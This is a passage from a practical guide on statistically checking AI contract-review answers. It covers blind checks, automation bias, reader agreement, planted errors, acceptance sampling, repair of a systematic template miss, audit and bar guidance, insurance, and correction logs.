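Another weakness of rechecking only the disagreements is that the AI's score can only improve, because whenever the expert changes his mind, he moves to the AI's answer. The ten changes would raise its precision from 29% to about a third. The expert also never rechecked documents on which he and the AI had made the same mistake, because they had not disagreed.

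Cameron suggests running the test in both directions, with an independent expert to judge the changes. A contract team can do this on a small scale with contracts whose answers two lawyers have already settled. Checkers first answer blind. For half the contracts, they then see reasoning that supports the correct answer, and for the other half, equally fluent reasoning that supports a wrong one. If the sound reasoning corrects ten mistakes and the faulty reasoning causes one, showing reasoning probably helps. If the faulty reasoning causes eight, the checkers should see less reasoning.

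### Why checkers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. In contract review, a checker may accept a highlighted clause without reading the exception in the next paragraph, or stop searching too early after seeing "not found".

An experiment with radiologists shows how strongly a wrong AI suggestion can sway a checker. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These percentages don't carry over to contracts, but they are a good reason not to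 assume that seniority protects a checker from being misled.

Checkers also overlook things more often when those things are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As tools became rarer, people decided more quickly that there was nothing to find.

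A sample of "not found" answers creates similar conditions. With nine misses in 300 contracts and 45 minutes per contract, a checker finds a miss about every 25 hours. Reading a contract is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a picture, so the effect may be weaker. But a person who has read 30 contracts without finding one has good reason to expect nothing in the next contract.

Experienced reviewers can also change their standard during a review without noticing. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues) describes tests with barristers during a billion-dollar Irish lawsuit. In one test, four barristers reviewed documents that software had ranked by likely relevance, so the share marked relevant should have fallen over time. For one barrister, it fell from 92% to 3% over nine batches. A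 colleague was still marking 100% of his documents as relevant after nine batches, and took another 17 to come down to 10%.

According to Harbison and colleagues, some reviewers had come to associate certain words with relevance, usually wrongly. Others had lost track of the criterion, although it was in their briefing notes. A contract checker might similarly start treating every clause headed "Assignment" as irrelevant to a change of control because the first 20 were. It makes sense to print the exact question and its definition on every checking form.

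Incentives may also matter. Harbison and colleagues argue that reviewers who know they are testing the discarded pile tend to apply a stricter definition of relevance, because every relevant document they find lowers the reported recall. The paper does not measure this effect separately. Two of the researchers developed one of the tools in the project, and the same incentive could affect a contract check by the team that chose the software.

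Finally, some disagreement comes from the task itself. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, cite an earlier claim by Voorhees that 65% recall and 65% precision are a practical limit for search systems, because people agree with each other only at about that level. They note that later methods reportedly did considerably better. Lawyers should agree more often on whether a contract requires consent than on whether an email is relevant to a lawsuit. Risk ratings are more like relevance judgments, especially without a written playbook.

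### A blind first pass and a logged second pass

Blind checks are the simplest protection against automation bias. The checker receives the contract, the question and its definition, but not the AI's answer. They write their own answer, copy the supporting passage if there is one, and save the result before seeing anything else. The team can give checkers an exported list of files, because a review grid usually shows the AI's answers as soon as it opens.

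If every contract in the queue comes from the "not found" pile, the checkers will soon work out what the AI answered, even if its answers are hidden. The order in the chicken-price case avoided this by requiring the party to mix documents from all piles before labelling them. A contract team can do the same with the 300 "not found" answers and 200 reported clauses from the consent example. About 199 of the 500 contracts, or 40% instead of 3%, would then contain a consent clause, which should also weaken the rare-target effect.

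The drawback is time. A checker can confirm a highlighted clause in minutes, but searching all 200 contracts where the AI reported a clause, without seeing its answer, takes 150 hours at 45 minutes each. Mixing in only 60 of them would take 45 hours and still raise the share of contracts with a clause to about 18%. Checkers could then use the highlights to confirm the clauses in the other 140, and the team would record which method it used for each answer.

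In the second pass, the team shows the checker the AI's answer and supporting passage wherever that answer differs from the checker's own. The checker keeps or changes the first answer and gives a reason. The team saves both of the checker's answers, because the difference between them shows how much the AI influenced the result. If the blind pass finds 12 misses and the checker withdraws three in the second pass, someone else should review those three before the team reports nine misses.

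The second pass should also include a random sample of the answers on which the checker and the AI agreed, mixed in with the disagreements. Otherwise the checker knows that one of the two must be wrong on every contract, and no one rereads the mistakes they share. In the Redgrave study, Keeling and colleagues made the first pass blind but limited the second to one kind of disagreement.

### A second reader

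A second reader can catch what the first one overlooked if they work separately. If they disagree, an adjudicator reads the contract and decides. The adjudicator should see both answers and the quoted passages without names, so that seniority doesn't affect the decision.

In the Irish project, the barristers worked in pairs, and each also received 10% of the partner's documents. This took little extra work and quickly showed when two people were starting to judge documents differently. In 12 reviews, the pairs agreed on 56% to 97% of the shared documents, and in four reviews they agreed on less than 80%. Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers often held firmly opposed views about the same document, though they had expected disagreements over fine points of interpretation.

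In five of these reviews, lawyers who knew the case well also read the shared documents as a quality check. Harbison and colleagues question whether this was worthwhile, because paired reviewers often agreed more with each other than with those lawyers. Their figures support only a weak version of that conclusion. Where the pairs agreed more with each other, the difference was at most five percentage points, and in one review both barristers agreed with the quality checker more often (74%) than with each other (66%). Two people with the same briefing may also share its mistakes, so agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right.

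Simple percentages mislead when clauses are rare. Suppose two lawyers separately read the same 300 contracts that the AI marked "not found", and an adjudicator confirms every clause that either of them found.

| | Second reader finds a clause | Second reader finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader finds a clause | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| First reader finds none | 2 | 289 | 291 |
| Total | 10 | 290 | 300 |

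The two readers agree on 297 of the 300 contracts, or 99%. But if the second reader had written "no clause" for every contract without opening a file, they would still have agreed on 291, or 97%.

Positive agreement ignores the contracts where both readers found nothing. It is twice the number of clauses that both found, divided by the sum of the two readers' totals, which gives 16/19, or 84%. For the reader who never opened a file, it would be zero. According to Harbison and colleagues, different reviewers of the same litigation documents rarely exceed 70%.

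Cohen's kappa, another common measure, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The first reader finds a clause in 3% of the contracts and the second in 3.33%. By chance, both would find a clause in 0.03 × 0.0333, or 0.1%, of the contracts, and neither would in 0.97 × 0.9667, or 93.8%. Chance agreement is therefore 93.9%. The readers actually agree on 99% of the contracts, so kappa is (0.99 − 0.939)/(1 − 0.939), or about 0.84. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

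The same table gives a rough catch rate for each reader. The first reader found eight of the second reader's ten clauses, or 80%, and the second found eight of the first reader's nine, or 89%. If the readers miss clauses independently of each other, the 300 contracts contain about 9 × 10/8, or 11.25, clauses in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

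The two readers together found 11 clauses, so on this estimate they missed almost none. The true number missed is probably higher, because a clause that is hard for one lawyer to find tends to be hard for another. If five more contracts had the requirement in a definition that both readers overlooked, the table would not show it.

### Planted errors and workload limits

A team can measure the catch rate more directly by planting errors. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The team can also test its checkers with the known-answer contracts it uses to test the AI.

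To plant errors, the team starts with contracts in which two lawyers have confirmed a consent clause. For a blind check, it only needs to add these contracts to the queue. If the checkers see the AI's answers, it changes the displayed answer to "not found". To test how well people check the clauses the AI reports, it can change a notice period from three months to two, or quote a passage without its exception. The team makes all changes in a separate copy of the table so that nobody acts on a planted error.

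Checkers should know that the team plants errors, but not where. The planted contracts have to look like the others, with ordinary file names and a similar mix of scans. The best clauses to plant are ones that the AI or a checker has missed before.

Suppose the team adds 40 contracts with planted misses to the 300 in the sample, and the checkers find 32 of the misses. The catch rate is 80%, with a Wilson interval of 65% to 90%. The extra contracts add 30 hours to the 225 hours for the sample. The team leaves the planted errors out of the error rate, as in other targeted tests. Planting errors also makes missed clauses more common in the queue, which may keep the checkers more alert. The measured catch rate may therefore be too high for a queue without planted errors.

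The team also needs to know how often checkers reject correct answers. It can include contracts that two lawyers have confirmed contain no consent clause, and count how often a checker claims to find one. In a blind check, a checker who makes this error has often mistaken a similar clause for a consent clause, such as a ban on assigning the contract that doesn't cover share sales.

These results can help a team set workload limits. The 24 reviewers in the Redgrave study worked an average of 47 hours each over seven business days, or almost seven hours a day. A checker who spends 45 minutes searching each contract gets through eight in six hours. If checkers catch fewer planted errors in the afternoon, the team can shorten their sessions or give them other work after lunch. Forty planted errors are too few to measure a small difference, but several rounds of checks may be enough.

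Reading times are also useful, because someone who regularly closes 18-page contracts after five minutes can't have searched them properly. The team should put the queue in random order and give each person contracts from many suppliers, so that one tired or mistaken checker doesn't decide the result for a whole supplier group.

Random order makes drift easier to spot. About 40% of the contracts in the mixed queue have a consent clause, so a checker who reads 100 contracts should find about 40 with the clause, with a standard deviation of about five. Someone who finds only 20 is almost certainly reading the question differently from the other checkers. In a queue of only "not found" answers, the expected number is three per 100 contracts, so a checker who finds none may have been unlucky.

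### Correcting the error rate for checker mistakes

Once a team has measured both rates, it can correct the observed error rate. Let p be the true error rate, c the catch rate and a the false-alarm rate. The answers that checkers mark as wrong include real errors they caught and correct answers they rejected:

observed rate = c × p + a × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate − a) / (c − a)

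This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It is usually written in terms of sensitivity (c) and specificity (1 − a).

In the consent example, the checkers found nine misses in 300 "not found" answers, an observed rate of 3%. If they catch 80% of misses and never reject a correct answer, the corrected rate is 0.03/0.80, or 3.75%. If they also reject 1% of correct answers, it is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. The table applies these rates to all 3,200 answers, assuming the AI found 760 clauses.

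| Catch rate | Correct answers rejected | Corrected error rate | Misses | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.0% | 96 | 89% |
| 80% | 0% | 3.75% | 120 | 86% |
| 60% | 0% | 5.0% | 160 | 83% |
| 80% | 1% | 2.5% | 81 | 90% |

Among 300 answers, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms, a third of the nine reported misses. If the observed rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number. The team can then conclude only that the true rate is low or that it measured the false-alarm rate badly.

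Measuring such a small false-alarm rate takes many checks. If the checkers accept 100 known correct answers without a false alarm, the rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. At 3%, the corrected error rate in the example would be zero, so the team couldn't rule out that all nine misses were false alarms. Having a second lawyer read the nine passages is much quicker, taking perhaps an hour. Once the lawyer has removed any false alarms, the team only needs to divide by the catch rate.

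The interval needs the same correction. The exact interval for nine misses in 300 is 1.4% to 5.6%, and dividing both ends by the catch rate of 0.80 gives 1.7% to 7.0%. This is still too narrow because the catch rate is also an estimate. If the catch rate is between 65% and 90%, the corrected error rate is between 3.3% and 4.6%, before accounting for uncertainty about the nine misses. Errors that checkers miss also raise the upper bound for a sample in which no errors were found. For 150 such answers, the upper bound is 2% if checkers catch every error and 2.5% if they catch 80%.

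The correction relies on the planted errors being about as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the AI answers "not found" for the 80 contracts whose definition of "Assignment" covers a share sale, and the checkers overlook the definition too. They can then catch only the 16 scattered misses, and in a sample of 300 they could expect to find about 1.2, or 0.4% of the sample. If they had caught 80% of the planted errors, which were all ordinary clauses, the corrected rate would be 0.5%, compared with a true rate of 3%.

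Checking three contracts in every family has the same weakness, because a lawyer who misreads the definition in the first contract will probably misread it in the other two. If each check independently had an 80% chance of catching a miss, at least one of the three would expose a complete failure 99% of the time, but one lawyer's checks would do so less often. Three different people should therefore read the three contracts, and the planted errors should include at least one requirement that depends on a definition.

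## Deciding whether a batch passes and repairing one that fails

After the checkers finish, somebody has to decide whether the company can use the table. The team should write down its limits before anyone opens a contract, because it is tempting to decide what counts as good enough after seeing the result.

### Setting the limits

Auditors call the highest error rate they are prepared to accept the tolerable rate. A contract team needs one for each question, because a wrong governing law is usually easier to live with than a missed consent clause. For "not found" answers, it can work the limit out from the recall it wants. If the AI found F real clauses and recall has to be at least R, the number of misses can be at most

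F × (1 − R) / R

In the consent example, the AI found 760 clauses. To reach 90% recall, it can miss at most 84 clauses, or 2.6% of the 3,200 "not found" answers. To reach 95%, it can miss at most 40, or 1.25%.

Whether to sample at all depends on the cost of a miss. At 45 minutes per contract and $500 an hour, the rate assumed for CUAD, searching one contract costs $375. If a miss costs $2,000, searching every contract pays for itself only when more than about 19% of the "not found" answers are misses. If a miss costs $500,0​00, that threshold falls to 0.075%. No reasonably sized sample can rule out such a low rate, so the team should read every contract with a supplier the company can't replace.

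A quotation that doesn't appear in the contract calls for action the first time anyone sees it, whatever the overall error rate. So does a sign that the model received only part of a file, as happened with the VA tool, because the same fault has probably affected other long files. The plan should list such errors and specify who stops the work when one is found.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories have long used acceptance sampling to decide whether to take a delivery. The inspector checks n items and accepts the delivery if at most c of them are defective. For a batch of AI answers with a true error rate p, the chance of acceptance is the sum of the binomial probabilities for 0 to c errors:

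P(accept) = sum over x = 0 to c of C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

Suppose a plan checks 150 answers and accepts the batch if at most 2 are wrong. If 5% of the answers in a batch are wrong, the chances of finding none, one or two errors are 0.05%, 0.36% and 1.41%, so the plan accepts about 2% of such batches. If only 1% are wrong, the chances are 22%, 34% and 25%, so the plan accepts 81% of the batches and rejects 19%, even though their error rate is one-fifth as high.

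A plan's operating curve plots the chance of accepting a batch against the batch's true error rate. The table shows a few points on the curves of three plans.

| True error rate | 59 checks, no errors allowed | 150 checks, up to 2 errors | 185 checks, up to 4 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 74% | 96% | over 99% |
| 1% | 55% | 81% | 96% |
| 2% | 30% | 42% | 69% |
| 3% | 17% | 17% | 35% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | 4% |

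The first plan, which allows no errors, rejects almost half of the batches with a 1% error rate, yet it accepts more of the batches with a 5% error rate than the other two plans do. The third plan takes 35 more checks than the second and rejects only 4% of the batches with a 1% error rate, but it accepts more batches with error rates in the middle of the range.

A pass under the 150-check plan therefore doesn't show that the error rate is below 2 in 150, or 1.3%. With two errors, the 95% upper bound is about 4.1%. The plan is too weak for the consent question, because a batch at the 2.6% limit would pass about 25% of the time. Checking 240 answers and still allowing only two errors lowers that to 5%, but it also rejects 43% of batches with an error rate of 1%. Reducing both the risk of passing a bad batch and the risk of rejecting a good one requires more checks.

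Some questions with acceptable error rates will fail by chance. If all 25 questions had a true error rate of 1%, the 150-check plan would reject about five. The team can plan larger samples for questions where a needless repair would be expensive, but it still needs the separate checks in each contract family.

### Stopping early and trying again

Under the 150-check plan, a batch fails at the third error, so the team can stop checking and reject it then. But if the team also stops early to accept, passing any batch with no errors in the first 50 checks, the chance of accepting a batch with a 5% error rate rises from 2% to about 9%.

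Drawing a new sample after a failure does more damage. A batch with a 3% error rate has a 17% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the team changes nothing and draws again after each failure, the batch has a 43% chance of passing within three attempts and a 60% chance within five. Anyone who sees only the last sample will think the batch passed on the first attempt.

A sequential test allows a look after every answer because its limits take the repeated looks into account. The best-known version comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it during the Second World War. Suppose the team wants to tell a 1% error rate from a 5% one, with a risk of about 5% of being wrong either way. The score starts at zero and changes with each answer:

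- a correct answer adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041
- a wrong answer adds ln(0.05/0.01), or +1.61

These are the logarithms of how much more likely each result is at a 5% error rate than at 1%. The batch passes when the score falls to −2.94 and fails when it rises to +2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05). It passes if the first 72 answers are all correct, and each error adds about 40 to the number of checks needed to pass. It fails if the second error comes within the first 8 checks, the third within 48 or the fourth within 88.

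This takes about 113 checks on average when the true rate is 1% and about 78 when it is 5%, compared with 185 for the fixed plan with similar risks. A batch with a rate in between can take more than 185. The team has to check the answers in random order. The ordinary confidence interval doesn't apply, because the errors found determined when the checking stopped. A team that wants a good estimate of the error rate as well as a decision should use a fixed sample.

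Relaxing the limit after a batch fails is another way to keep trying for a pass. Ahmadia and colleagues advise lawyers in litigation to leave room to renegotiate their targets, and to accept a disappointing result if improving it would cost too much. In litigation the other side has to agree, but a company checking its own contracts has no other side, so someone who depends on the table, such as the head of procurement, should approve any change.

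### Repairing the template failure

In the consent example, the sample of 300 "not found" answers contained nine misses. The estimated rate of 3% is above the 2.6% limit, so the table fails. Correcting only those nine answers would leave 87 misses among the other 3,191, or 2.7%, so the repair also has to cover the contracts that nobody checked.

**Finding the cause.** Seven of the nine misses come from one supplier's template. A lawyer reads them side by side and notices that the consent requirement in clause 14 depends on the definition of "Assignment". To test whether this is the cause, the team copies one contract and writes the share sale directly into clause 14. If the AI now reports the clause, the definition was the problem. If it doesn't, the team has to keep looking, perhaps for a page missing from the text the model received.

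**The team lists every contract with the same feature.** Here the feature is the definition, which other suppliers' contracts may also contain, so the team searches the text of all 4,000 contracts for definitions of "Assignment" or "Transfer" that mention shares, ownership or control. Suppose it finds 110 contracts, the supplier's 80 and 30 from other suppliers, all with the answer "not found". The team also checks the answers to other questions, because the same definition could have produced a wrong answer about whether the company may assign the contract.

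**Rechecking all 110 contracts** might take about nine hours, at five minutes each instead of 45, because the checkers now know where to look. They confirm the 80 misses and find six more among the other 30 contracts. After the corrections, the table has ten misses left.

The corrections fix this table, but the AI would misread the definition again in the next batch. The team adds an instruction to look up defined terms and reruns the consent question on all 4,000 contracts, because a change that improves the answers for some contracts can worsen them for others, as Wu and Xiao found when they supplied missing definitions. The team keeps the 86 human corrections in the table and compares them with the AI's new answers to see whether the instruction worked. It then reads every contract whose answer has changed, except those in the group of 110. If the instruction doesn't help, a person will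 have to read contracts with such definitions in future batches.

**The repaired table needs a fresh sample.** The old sample is no longer a fair test because the team used its errors to choose the repair and then corrected them. Checkers draw 240 answers at random from the current "not found" pile and apply the same limit of two errors. If the rerun introduced no new errors, the ten remaining misses are 0.3% of that pile, and the table has a 96% chance of passing. If the team had corrected only the nine misses from the sample, the chance would have been 4%.

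Ahmadia and colleagues recommend repeating the validation on "the affected population" after a repair. For contracts, that should mean the whole table if the AI reran all of it. They also advise keeping a record of the first failure, and suggest that a repaired and retested review may be easier to defend than an untested one.

### How auditors treat errors with a common feature

ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, covers much of this for financial auditors. It defines a tolerable rate of deviation for tests of a company's internal controls, such as a manager's approval of each payment. In IAASA's Irish edition, the auditor sets this rate and seeks "an appropriate level of assurance" that the actual rate does not exceed it. The standard also covers the two mistakes on the operating curve, which here are trusting controls that don't work and distrusting controls that do.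 It says the first is the auditor's main concern because it is more likely to lead to a wrong opinion on the accounts.

ISA 530 requires auditors to investigate the errors they find. Its explanatory notes say that if errors share a feature, such as a location, product line or period of time, the auditor "may decide" to identify all the items with that feature and extend the work to them. A contract team should always do this. An auditor gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole, which a small group of errors may not affect, but the company will rely on the table for each supplier separately.

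Auditors also can't drop an error from the estimate just because they know its cause. They may leave it out of the projection only if it is a rare anomaly, and even then they count its effect in the total. A contract team can treat the supplier's template similarly. After checking all 80 contracts that use it, the team knows they contain exactly 80 misses. The rest of the sample had two misses in 293, which projects to about 21 among the other 3,120 contracts. The total is 101, close to the true figure of 96.

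This works because the contract families were recorded before the check. If the team could exclude each of the nine misses by inventing a separate explanation for it, they would project zero misses in the remaining contracts. That is a good reason for the standard to require "a high degree of certainty" before an auditor treats an error as an anomaly.

If a sample doesn't support a conclusion, ISA 530 suggests that the auditor ask management to investigate and correct the errors, or change the further tests, for example by extending the sample. A team that extends a sample needs a new acceptance limit that accounts for the first check. The IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, is consulting until December 15, 2026, on changes that address new technology. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* covers ISA 330, 500 and 520, but not ISA 530.

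### When an earlier test covers a new batch

ABA Formal Opinion 512, an advisory ethics opinion that the American Bar Association issued in July 2024, uses contract review as an example. Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses generative AI to summarise many long contracts doesn't necessarily have to read them all if they have already tested the tool on a smaller subset, by comparing its summaries with the contracts, and found it accurate. The opinion adds that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, and that the lawyer remains fully responsible for the work.

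The example supports spot checks in principle, but it gives no sample size, selection method or limit on errors. A lawyer who tests 20 contracts and finds no errors can rule out only error rates above about 14%, and only if the 20 were a random sample. The example also leaves open whether the subset comes from the contracts under review or from earlier work. A subset of the current contracts is an acceptance sample for the batch, but a test on earlier work may be a poor guide to the AI's accuracy on the new contracts. For instance, a random check of 300 answers from last year's contracts might find no errors, but if a tenth of this year's contracts use a new template that the AI always misreads, the error rate is now at least 10%.

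The opinion goes further, saying that a tool designed for legal work "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to rely on its results. An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong and reports that Mississippi's Opinion No. 267 repeats the sentence word for word. The criticism is fair with regard to experience, which makes a tool look better than it is because users rarely see its misses. A recorded test that includes "not found" answers is much better evidence.

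An earlier test applies to a new batch only if the model, prompt, settings and question wording are the same. Vendors sometimes update a model without telling their customers, so the team should rerun its known-answer contracts before each batch. The new contracts also have to resemble the tested ones. If 3,000 of 4,000 contracts come from families in the earlier test and have similar scan quality, the team can take a smaller sample from those and put most of its effort into the other 1,000. It should still sample some contracts from the familiar families, in case something has changed that nobody recorded.

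Other professional bodies put more weight on the duty to check. The short answer in the Alaska Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025) is that lawyers have an ethical duty to review AI output to ensure that it is free from errors, with no exception for sampling. Taken literally, this would rule out partial checks, since no sample can ensure that the other answers are free from errors. According to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026), Alabama's opinion creates no new obligations but applies existing ones to generative AI and to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps on their own. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaces a 2023 version, also covers agentic AI. The Singapore Ministry of Law's *Launch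 of Guide for Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Legal Sector* (2026) says lawyers remain "ultimately responsible for all work products".

### What insurers accept

Buyers of companies often take out warranty and indemnity insurance, which pays if the seller's statements about the business are untrue. The insurer wants to know how carefully the buyer examined the contracts. Marsh's *Utilising AI in Due Diligence for W&I insurance* describes what these insurers accept. Marsh brokers these policies, so it knows the market but also has an interest in presenting AI-assisted reviews as insurable.

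For large sets of standard contracts, Marsh recommends that people read the underlying templates before the AI reviews anything. This could have prevented the failure in the consent example, because a lawyer reading the supplier's template would probably have noticed the definition of "Assignment". The AI then reviews all the contracts, and people check a sample. If they find errors, they expand the sample until they can tell whether the problem is isolated or comes from the configuration. If the configuration is changed, the AI should ordinarily review every contract again, and people should then do another check. This is close to the repair procedure above, although an auditor would need much stronger evidence to call an error isolated.

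Marsh reports that insurers have accepted a human check of 1% of about 10,000 tenancy agreements based on standard forms. Even if all 100 sampled agreements were right, up to about 300 of the 10,000 could still be wrong, by the rule of three. A form used for only 50 of the agreements would have about a 60% chance of not appearing in the sample. Reading each template first partly makes up for this weakness, but only for templates the team knows about.

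The AI's report in such a review often lists only the contracts that deviate from the template, so the sample has to include contracts the report doesn't mention. Marsh also says that insurers won't support a review without human involvement, and that a lawyer must contribute to any legal analysis or risk rating.

A buyer who skips these checks may have trouble later even if no insurer is involved. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Due Diligence Applications Need Rigorous Human Oversight* (2026) warns that failing to investigate AI output thoroughly could lead to claims after a deal closes, including for fraud and breach of representations.

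If an AI tool repeats the same error many times, it can be hard to say whether the losses count as one claim or many under a law firm's own liability insurance. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan describe this problem on the law firm Slaughter and May's blog, summarising a report by the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market. Suppose a firm's tool misses a clause in 80 contracts, each miss costs a client $20,000, and the firm pays the first $50,000 of every claim. If the misses count as one claim for $1.6 million, the insurer owes up to $1.55 million, depending on the policy limit. If they count as 80 claims, each is below $50,000 and the insurer owes nothing.

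The report also distinguishes between a person's failure to notice an AI error, which an underwriter may be willing to cover, and a fault in the firm's systems or software, which professional liability policies generally exclude. A systematic error that gets past a spot check could be either. Underwriters are beginning to ask for evidence of how firms control their use of AI, including how people review its output. A firm can provide this more easily if it has kept records of its limits, samples and repairs.

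## Recording corrections and using them to improve the system

Each check shows whether the AI answered one question about one contract correctly. If the team records every result in enough detail in a correction log, it can identify the errors the AI keeps making, try a fix and test whether it worked.

### What to write down

The table shows a log entry for one of the nine misses in the consent example.

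| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Contract and family | Contract 2117, supplier's template |
| Question | Consent question, second wording |
| AI's answer and source passage | "Not found", no passage |
| Model, prompt and settings | Model version, third prompt, run of May 4 |
| Reason for the check and chance of selection | Random sample of "not found" answers, 300 in 3,200 |
| Blind check | Yes |
| Human answer and source passage | Consent required, clause 14 and the definition of "Assignment" |
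| Did the AI have the text? | Yes, both passages were in the file |
| Type of error | Miss |
| Reason | The requirement depends on a definition |
| Adjudication | A second lawyer agreed |

Most of these fields take seconds to record during the check and are hard to recover later. The chance of selection is the easiest to forget, and without it the team can't correctly weight results that combine random and targeted checks. The log also needs to keep the AI's original answer, because the next run may overwrite it in the table.

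The team should log the answers it confirms as well as those it changes. In the sample of 300, checkers changed nine answers and confirmed 291. A log of only the nine changes wouldn't show whether they had read 300 contracts or 3,000. It also wouldn't show the pattern that led the team to the template failure, which was that the AI was wrong in all seven contracts with the supplier's template and in two of the other 293. The log should also have one status for answers nobody has opened and another for answers somebody marked as verified along with 200 others in a single click.

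### Why everyday corrections are a biased sample

Most corrections come from people using the table for their work. They usually open the clauses the AI reported, because there is a passage to look at. If they check all 800 reported consent clauses and nothing else, the log will contain the 40 false extractions but none of the 96 misses. Recall calculated from this log would be 760 out of 760, or 100%, when the true figure is 89%.

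In medicine, this is called verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose screening test was positive, so they rarely find out about the sick patients the screening test missed. The screening test then seems to detect a larger share of sick patients than it does.

Checking a few "not found" answers doesn't remove the bias by itself. Suppose people also check a random tenth of the 3,200 "not found" answers and find ten misses. Recall calculated from the raw log is then 760/770, or 99%. Because the sample was one in ten, each of those misses represents ten, so the weighted recall is 760/860, or 88%.

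Everyday corrections also depend on which answers people need. Suppose the finance department opened 600 renewal dates and corrected 30, while the lawyers opened ten liability caps and corrected two. The log would contain more corrected renewal dates, but the error rate would be 5% for renewal dates and 20% for caps. These rates apply only to the answers people chose to open.

### When wrong corrections teach the system

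A wrong correction does more harm once the AI learns from it. In an earlier example, checkers rejected 60 of the 800 reported consent clauses, 20 of them wrongly. If the team then gives the model all 60 as examples of clauses it should not report, 20 of those examples will be clauses it should report.

If the model follows the examples perfectly on a similar batch of 4,000 contracts, it will report 740 clauses, and the checkers will confirm them all. The log will show that precision has risen from 92.5% to 100%, but recall will have fallen from 89% to 86%. The 20 newly missed clauses will be among the "not found" answers, which nobody checks, so no later correction will reveal the mistake. Cameron describes such a loop in the Redgrave study, where documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected went back into the software as training data.

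If a lawyer carelessly confirms a wrong notice period without reading the clause, and the team later trains the model on confirmed answers, the model can learn to repeat the mistake. A team can reduce this risk by training only on answers that came from blind checks or that a second person has confirmed. It can also sample the "not found" results after every round of changes to catch clauses the model missed.

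### Deciding what a correction should change

A correction shows that one answer was wrong, but the cause may lie in the question, the company's rules, the files or the model. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes how lawyers distinguished these causes while refining a system that compares confidentiality agreements with a company's playbook. The system asks a language model narrow yes-or-no questions about each agreement, and ordinary software combines the answers using fixed rules.

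In one case, a question asked whether the parties had to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure". The playbook had no requirement about timing, so the lawyers removed those words from the question and left the rule unchanged. In another, the model had answered every question correctly, but the rule combined the answers in a way that flagged too many clauses. The lawyers simplified the rule and retested it on several clauses with different structures, including the disputed one. In the third case, the rule worked as intended, but the lawyers decided that the flagged clause needed no action in that agreement. They recorded an exception instead of narrowing the rule, which could have caused it to miss a real problem in a future contract.

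These cases are illustrations, and Malik and colleagues, who work for Fujitsu, don't measure how much the corrections improved the system. But the cases show why the log needs a reason for each change. If it had contained only "flag removed" for the second and third cases, someone might have weakened a correct rule.

Rewriting the prompt is usually the easiest fix. When a report on a contract has missed something, one lawyer interviewed for *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) rereads the prompt and may make it more prescriptive. If the prompt looks fine, the lawyer adds the missing information to the report by hand.

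Better questions can make a large difference. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) tested software-written questions for extracting details from documents. Averaged over four datasets, they scored 18.6 points higher than the strongest alternative on a 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from basing the questions on what the documents contained, and repeated refinement added only 5.4 points. The software didn't learn from users' corrections, so the study shows how much wording matters rather than how much a correction log would help. A contract team may also fit a question too closely to the contracts it has just corrected. For example, "Does a definition of Assignment include a sale of shares?" would catch the supplier's template but miss a contract that uses "Transfer" instead.

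The team can also add corrected clauses to the prompt as examples. A few examples can show the model what a short definition doesn't make clear, such as whether a notice-only clause counts. But they can also make the model more likely to miss other forms of the clause, especially if every example is a clause it previously missed. The team should include some correct "not found" answers from similar contracts.

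Corrections can also show that the playbook is out of date. If the lawyers accept 75-day payment terms in 20 contracts although the playbook allows only 60 days, the company may have changed its position without writing it down. Somebody with authority over the playbook has to decide whether to change the limit. If the software adjusted it automatically, a series of concessions to difficult suppliers could become company policy. If the limit rises to 75 days, a red flag that was correct under the old limit would be wrong under the new one, so the log needs to record the playbook version for every risk rating.

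### Systems that learn from corrections

Some systems store the guidance they receive and apply it to later cases. *Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested one called ARIA on 13,101 clauses from CUAD. The model classified each clause by type, then prompted itself with a series of questions to assess its confidence. If its confidence was low, it could request advice from an expert. ARIA stored this advice and retrieved it when a similar clause appeared.

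| System, all using GPT-4o | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 48.7% |
| Up to 2,000 questions to the expert, about clauses chosen at random | 54.9% |
| Equivalent guidance stored in advance | 57.4% |
| ARIA, up to 2,000 questions | 63.6% |

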